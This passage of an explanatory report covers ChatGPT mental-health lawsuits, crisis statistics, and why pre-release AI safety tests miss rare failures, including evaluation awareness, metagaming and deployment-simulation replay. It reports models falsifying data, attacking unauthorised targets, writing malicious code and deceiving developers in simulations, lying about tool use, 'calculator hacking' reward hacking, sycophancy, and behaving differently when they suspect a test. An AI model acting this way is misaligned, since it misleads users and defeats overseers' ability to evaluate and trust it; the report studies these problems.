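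OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI also argued that his own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use" of the product had caused or contributed to the harm, and that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle such cases with care, transparency and respect.

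The two sides' figures can both be true. A model that gives the right advice 100 times and the wrong advice at other times fits OpenAI's description of safeguards that become less reliable as a conversation grows. The dispute is partly about how to classify the failure. If asking for dangerous information was misuse, ChatGPT gave harmful help to someone who had sought it. The parents instead treat their son as a vulnerable user whom the product should have protected, which means he did not seek the harm. The second view fits OpenAI's stated intentions better, because the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and guide such users towards help.

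Ordinary tests at the time were poorly suited to finding this. Fortune's report on the lawsuit also covered a study of how chatbots respond to questions about suicide. Its researchers acknowledged as a limitation that they had tested only single-turn conversations, although young people who treat a chatbot as a companion commonly have longer ones.

### How many users show signs of crisis

Two months later OpenAI published its first estimates of how common such conversations are, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company gave only percentages. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, which makes it possible to convert the percentages into numbers of people:

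| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The estimates do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would be in crisis whatever software they used, and there is no comparison group to show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse. The same person can also appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that its figures might change substantially, because small differences in method have a large effect when the behaviour is so rare.

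Even so, if ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent, that would be 12,000 people a week.

OpenAI also reported how well its models responded. It had updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote model answers, rated responses and advised on what a good response looks like. Automated graders then scored the earlier and updated versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind:

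| Kind of conversation | Earlier GPT-5: acceptable responses | Updated GPT-5: acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Serious mental health symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the low scores do not mean that the earlier GPT-5 failed most distressed users. They are still striking for a model that had been ChatGPT's default since August. When OpenAI released the model, it reported over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than with GPT-4o. That comparison could not show how much room for improvement remained. OpenAI later studied the problem and built a harder test, which showed that the model still had a lot of room to improve.

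The clinicians' own ratings showed a smaller improvement. Across more than 1,800 responses, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so for many responses they had no shared view of what the model should have said. OpenAI estimated that in real use the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% for mental health and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. All of these measurements come from OpenAI and depend on its definitions of a good response.

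OpenAI built a separate set of difficult long conversations based on real situations. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable as these conversations went on.

### Danger spread over several conversations

A user can also reveal distress in one conversation and ask a harmless-looking question in another, and each conversation may pass a safety check on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a fix the company announced in May 2026. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a separate model writes short factual notes called safety summaries. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time if a later request raises a serious safety concern.

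OpenAI tested this with conversations that imitated high-risk situations. When the danger emerged over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could take a model from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

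Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. The system covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It was not designed for delusions or dependence on the chatbot that develop slowly, which are the harms most closely related to the sycophancy of April 2025.

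### From family lawsuits to state lawsuits

More private lawsuits followed the Raines', and a California court has combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners, who had already filed a dozen suits, filed four more on 14 October 2026. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

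On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that the company knowingly marketed a dangerous product, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

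On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent.

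OpenAI's review of the April update supports part of that last allegation. It confirms that the company rewarded the model for answers users liked, that the model became sycophantic, and that good user ratings helped persuade the company to release the update. It does not support the claim of a deliberate plan. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its August 2025 statement denied that its goal was to hold people's attention.

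OpenAI told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. An average can hide the heaviest users, who matter most here. If 99 teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on it and one spent eight hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

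Texas filed its own suit on 23 October. It asked for an order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and require a court-appointed evaluator to approve each new model. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, points out that Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy financial support from Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff also notes that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, which had allowed users to make fake pornography from photographs, including photographs of children. This is a reason to examine the Texas allegations carefully, but it does not affect whether they are true.

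The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI is likely to argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used it, and that it has since added strong protections. The first two arguments would not settle whether OpenAI described its product honestly. To judge that, a court would need to know what the company had learned from its tests and staff before each release, and most of that evidence is still internal to OpenAI.

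## 2025 and 2026: why tests before release miss failures

GPT-4o passed OpenAI's checks in April 2025 because none of the tests that decided its release measured flattery. Tests can also miss failures that their designers had in mind. The failure may be too rare to turn up, the test inputs may differ from what users send, or the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Running more tests helps only when rarity is the reason the tests missed the failure.

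### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, each test has a chance of 1 − *p* of passing, and the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and therefore:

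*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the failure rate were above 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests. So when *n* tests produce no failures, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, and call this the rule of three.

A million tests without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million. In a product with 500 million conversations a week, that allows up to 1,500 failures a week. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur about 50 times a week in that product, but a million tests would have about a 90% chance of missing it. To show with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

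The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the developer notices every failure. If the grader overlooks one failure in five, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. The tests must also be independent. A million results from running 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each reveal little about other prompts. If one real prompt in 10,000 triggers a failure, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test prompts will, however often the developer repeats them.

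### Forecasting from the worst test inputs

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a test that records a single answer would usually miss a jailbreak that works once in 1,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They use these probabilities, including very small ones, to predict what will happen at a larger scale.

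Much of the risk in real use comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method therefore estimates how the highest value grows as the number of prompts increases:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt.
2. Convert each one to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(*share*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *share* is the fraction of test prompts that score at least as high.
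4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line here. In practical terms, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* for the worst prompt by about the same factor. In this example with invented numbers, the factor is three quarters:

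| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2.1% |

If the model answers each prompt once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is about 63%.

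Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and compared the forecast with the result for up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure the developer.

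A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the truth were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, rather than of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer.

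They also applied the method to misaligned choices. They gave a Claude model 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its own weights elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The error rose to 14 points when no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

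The method assumes that test prompts are like those in real use, but users find new purposes for a model, and attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Each forecast also depends on only ten prompts, so it can change considerably with the choice of test set. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 test prompts to 500 million weekly conversations is a 500,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but lacked the resources to check. The developer must also know which behaviour to measure.

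### Inputs unlike real use

A test written in advance covers only the failures that someone foresaw, and developers often write tests after a failure has occurred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test the company developed after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hard problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, had been central to that incident. In the new test, the model attempts such problems while an easier target, which it has no permission to attack, is available as bait. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, substantially attacked the bait in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services during unusually difficult challenges, so it gives limited evidence about other tasks.

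Small differences between a test and real use can greatly change how a model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A developer who tested only one version of the instructions could misjudge the rate of such attacks under the other by a factor of 30.

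Many tests also omit parts of the product. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, first without the policy that tells an agent when to ask for the user's approval, and then with it. The policy is on by default for users. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The results without the policy therefore overstate how often Sol's users would experience such outcomes and how much the two models differ.

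Developers often choose difficult prompts for their tests because nearly every recent model passes the easy ones. OpenAI built several of Astra's safety tests this way, as it had GPT-5's mental health tests, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. If a model fails on 20% of such prompts, and they make up 1 in 1,000 real conversations, it will fail in 1 of every 5,000 conversations. If they make up 1 in a million, it will fail in 1 of every 5 million. The test score is the same in both cases, and only data from real use can show how common such prompts are.

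Difficult prompts can also distort comparisons between models. If two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and the developer keeps only the prompts on which the first model failed, the first will score 0% on the new test and the second about 90%. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts has a similar bias, because the company had attacking models write them to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the earlier models' lower scores were expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which helps to show whether Astra resists new attacks but does not make the comparison with older models fair.

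### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues made an early systematic measurement of evaluation awareness in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and others from real use, and asked nine leading models which were tests. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. According to the summary in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

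Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. They used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked 12 models questions such as whether anyone was likely to use the answer or only to score it. They chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a question that works for one model can be nearly useless for another. Needham's team had chosen five questions that worked well for one model and used them for all. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model did best.

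These scores partly reflect how the researchers assembled the material. Every model Li and colleagues tested rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The identity of the model that had written a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference. The real conversations came from public collections, which probably differ from any company's actual traffic.

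Some of the apparent recognition may be only familiarity with the format of benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separates format from context in an experiment with 5,733 prompts. The best open model scored only 0.622, and two models that had seemed good at recognising tests fell to about the level of guessing. Models that write out their reasoning do better at recognising tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compares versions of three models with and without this reasoning. The reasoning versions suspected a test 9 to 31 percentage points more often, even though the system prompt stated that they were helping a real user.

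Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it would notice one unprompted. Researchers can instead count how often it mentions being tested, which Anthropic calls verbalised evaluation awareness, but this misses any recognition the model does not put into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this unspoken recognition in the activations of six open models, which are the numbers a model computes while processing text. They recorded each model's activations for 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two gave a direction that they could use to classify other prompts.

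At the best layer of every model, this separated benchmark questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal was almost unrelated to what the model wrote about the same prompt. Heidari and colleagues compared real conversations with standard benchmark questions, so the signal may partly reflect format, as in the experiment with the 5,733 prompts. Still, the result suggests that a model may have noticed a test even if its reasoning doesn't mention one.

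### What developers' system cards report

By late 2025, models' ability to recognise tests had begun to limit what developers could conclude from their own testing. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The model had often said it was being tested. Because the suite consisted of variants of just three stories, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests when it did not say so.

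In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower rate of verbalised test awareness than its predecessor. But *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's warning that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Anthropic reported the same problem with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, it said that verbalised awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models, including on alignment tests. A lower rate is therefore hard to interpret, though a higher one is still a clear warning.

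Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm false data would do. By the rule of three, its rate with that explanation was probably below 0.015%.

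That limit applies to real use only if Astra behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. Across Apollo's tests, it expressed this suspicion in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

### How training produces reasoning about graders

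In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined where this reasoning comes from. They define metagaming as reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, when that is not part of the task as presented. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is being tested. In one example, a model told not to use code considered using it anyway, reasoned that a monitor would see it, and then followed the instruction.

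The researchers studied part of the reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o3 model more capable, before any safety training. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. The model never wrote this on capability tests, but broader metagaming increased on both kinds of test. The increase also appeared where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain it. A plausible explanation is that thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward on many tasks.

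More metagaming did not consistently come with better behaviour. In one test, the model was asked to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers, and it had an incentive to falsify them. As training progressed, it reasoned more about who might be checking, but it took the misaligned action about as often at the end as at the start.

Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a third test, about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model in this third test had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only learned to stop writing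 about the grader.

Metagaming was much rarer in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between OpenAI staff and Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. The model showed no sign of recognising that it was in real use in any of these cases.

### Whether recognition changes conduct

Models that mention being tested often behave better than those that do not, but this does not show that recognising the test caused the difference. An obvious temptation may make it easy to identify both the test and the wrong action. Experiments that change whether the model treats the task as a test, while keeping the task the same, provide stronger evidence.

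The simplest way to check whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested is to tell it that it is. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A similar sentence sharply reduced cheating in peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. These results show that believing it is being tested can change a model's behaviour, but not how much this belief distorts ordinary tests, where the model is told nothing. Without the added sentence, most models in *Value Leakage* gave little or no sign of suspecting a test. The sentence may also have worked as a hint to be careful.

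Other researchers edit the chain of thought, adding or deleting remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. One study from 2025 found that such edits changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open models. The studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so both results may be right. Deleting a remark also may not remove the model's recognition that it is being tested, because the internal signal and the written text were only loosely related in Heidari and colleagues' experiment.

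A third approach changes the model's activations directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it acted during a test as it did with real users. This method could eventually correct for test recognition, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom have. A model trained to behave differently during tests may also be easier to correct than one that developed the difference unintentionally.

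A model may also behave less safely when it suspects a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that a model's response to dangerous requests depends on which kind of test it suspects. If it thinks the test measures its abilities, it is more likely to comply. A model might also behave recklessly because it believes that nothing in a simulation can cause harm. Test results can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety, so a developer cannot correct for the bias by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

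Critics applied this argument to Astra's perfect result on the ExploitGym test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the situation was contrived and easy to recognise, and notes that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI has since distinguished more clearly between metagaming and what it calls oversight gaming, in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning in this test was mostly about whether the problem was meant to be impossible, while Sol also reasoned about the bait. This weakens the critics' argument, because suspecting an unfair problem is different from noticing a trap, but it does not refute it, because OpenAI's monitor can assess only the reasoning that Astra writes down.

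### Making tests more realistic

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the signs that reveal a test. They started with Petri, a program in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. Without further guidance, the model running the test may produce suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the researchers copied the tools and system prompt of Claude Code as closely as they could.

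To check the result, they took tasks from their staff's real use of Claude Code and reran them in the simulation. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one, and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new simulation more realistic than the original Petri in 74% of cases.

The improvement was much smaller for the most important scenarios, in which the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Models could still tell these transcripts from real ones, often because the situations were more sensitive and higher-stakes than everyday work. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers found no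 confirmed sabotage in any of the four models tested.

Souly and colleagues distinguish two causes of a model's suspicion that it is being tested: an unrealistic environment and the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind of suspicion, but the second may be unavoidable because developers want to test models on high-stakes tasks before assigning them those tasks in real use. If a model later receives the same tasks in real use, however, it should be just as suspicious, so the test would still be a reasonable guide to its conduct. This holds only if the simulation contains no other clue that it is a test and the model never becomes confident during real use that the situation is real.

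The testing method can also hide a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model mentions a test, Petri can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. This may remove the model's suspicion or only hide it. Souly and colleagues expect the second effect to be minor with current models. Models recognise replayed real conversations as tests less often than they recognise ordinary evaluations.

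### Severe situations that ordinary use seldom produces

Tests remain necessary despite these problems, because they can put a model in dangerous situations that would rarely arise in ordinary use. In UK AISI's security challenges, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the challenge, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made legitimate contributions to win their trust. No real project was involved, so nobody was harmed. Discovering the same behaviour in real use would have required an unusually hard task, repeated failure and internet access left on by mistake, and would have exposed real developers to the attack.

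A simulation also lets testers repeat a situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, as UK AISI did with the instructions about internet access. A few real incidents would seldom allow such a comparison. UK AISI's records showed that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Jones and colleagues caution that deliberate searches can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. The severity of a failure found this way does not indicate how likely it is.

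Astra often considered that the security challenges might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that a challenge is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting outside their limits, and Astra could make the same mistake. UK AISI is running further experiments to find out how much this suspicion affects Astra's behaviour.

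## 2025 and 2026: forecasting failures by replaying past conversations

A developer whose chatbot is already in use can test a new model on the millions of messages its users have written, instead of inventing realistic inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well OpenAI can forecast misbehaviour by replaying past conversations using an unreleased model, a method called deployment simulation.

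The work grew out of a study that Williams and two colleagues published in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's earlier research could predict whether a behaviour was about to become much more common. In April 2026 OpenAI still called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

### How a replay works

Deployment simulation has five steps:

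1. **Sample.** The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
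4. **Estimate.** The developer adds any new kinds to the list and fixes a grading prompt for each one. A grading model applies these prompts, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The conversation openings are a random sample of real use, so nobody has to guess which inputs will matter. The method can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour the old model never showed, because only the opening comes from the old conversation. The last step makes the method unusually easy to check, because a forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies can turn out to be wrong, unlike a score on a set of difficult prompts.

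### The test on four models

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models that OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026: the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

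The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, help with violence and encouraging delusions. Most of the other nine concern honesty. They include inventing a tool's result, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and promising to keep working in the background.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in a public archive on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. The team could not have fitted them to the outcomes, but made them after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

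The researchers compared the method with two alternatives. One was to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The other was to use OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the content categories.

### How good the forecasts were

The simplest question is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. On the nine categories that both methods cover, the results across three releases were:

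| Changes counted | Replay predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold (13 cases) | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| All (27 cases) | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Across all 20 categories, replay was right about 84% of the changes of at least 1.5-fold.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them come from the retrospective studies. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without extremism, replay would lead by only two cases, with nine of ten correct against seven. But those three misses also show that fixed tests can fail to detect real changes. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, extremist content in real conversations rose from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies, while the test score did not change.

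Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always much more common than others, so the previous model's rates would also correlate with the real ones.

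The assumption of no change is therefore a demanding rival. To compare it with replay, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real outcome would be if the forecast were correct. For a rare behaviour with a forecast rate *r* and a real rate *q*, the penalty is very nearly:

*r* − *q* ln *r*

The penalty is lowest when *r* equals *q*. For GPT-5.4, replay had a lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories than the assumption of no change, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The *p*-value was 0.66, so the result does not support the claim that replay is better overall.

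Replay could win more categories and still lose on average because the penalty gives more weight to common behaviours. A few large errors and successes dominated the result, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
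| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Replay correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which the assumption of no change missed. It predicted that invented facts would become less common, but they became more common. Overall, replay was less accurate than assuming no change. Excluding its two worst categories would have reversed that result, while excluding lying about tools would have widened the gap.

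Replay also beat the assumption of no change more often when the real rate changed a lot. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This would be expected of a method with some error, since assuming no change is nearly right when the rate barely changes. A developer cannot know in advance which behaviours will change, but it most needs to know about the large changes.

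Replay's forecasts beat those from the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a *p*-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction made their own method look worse, which counts in their favour. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made before release, showed no significant advantage over either alternative.

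### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had a habit of using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Someone who asked for the total cost of a trip, for example, might think the model had looked something up when it had only multiplied two numbers. OpenAI had not seen this behaviour in earlier models and named it "calculator hacking". It was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study.

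OpenAI classes it as reward hacking. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model had learned to invoke search superficially. This points to a fault in the training rewards, which must have favoured using the browser without checking whether the model had searched for anything. The answer to the sum may well have been correct, but the behaviour was still misalignment because neither users nor developers wanted the model to pretend to search, and it misled users about where the answer came from.

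Williams and colleagues tested whether replay would have caught calculator hacking. They had GPT-5.1 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5, and their automated audit detected the behaviour in the new replies, so OpenAI could have found it before release. A search of the old logs would have missed it, because GPT-5 had not behaved this way in the original conversations.

This was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the four deployments. The audit caught it, but the behaviour was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it. They describe the result as limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

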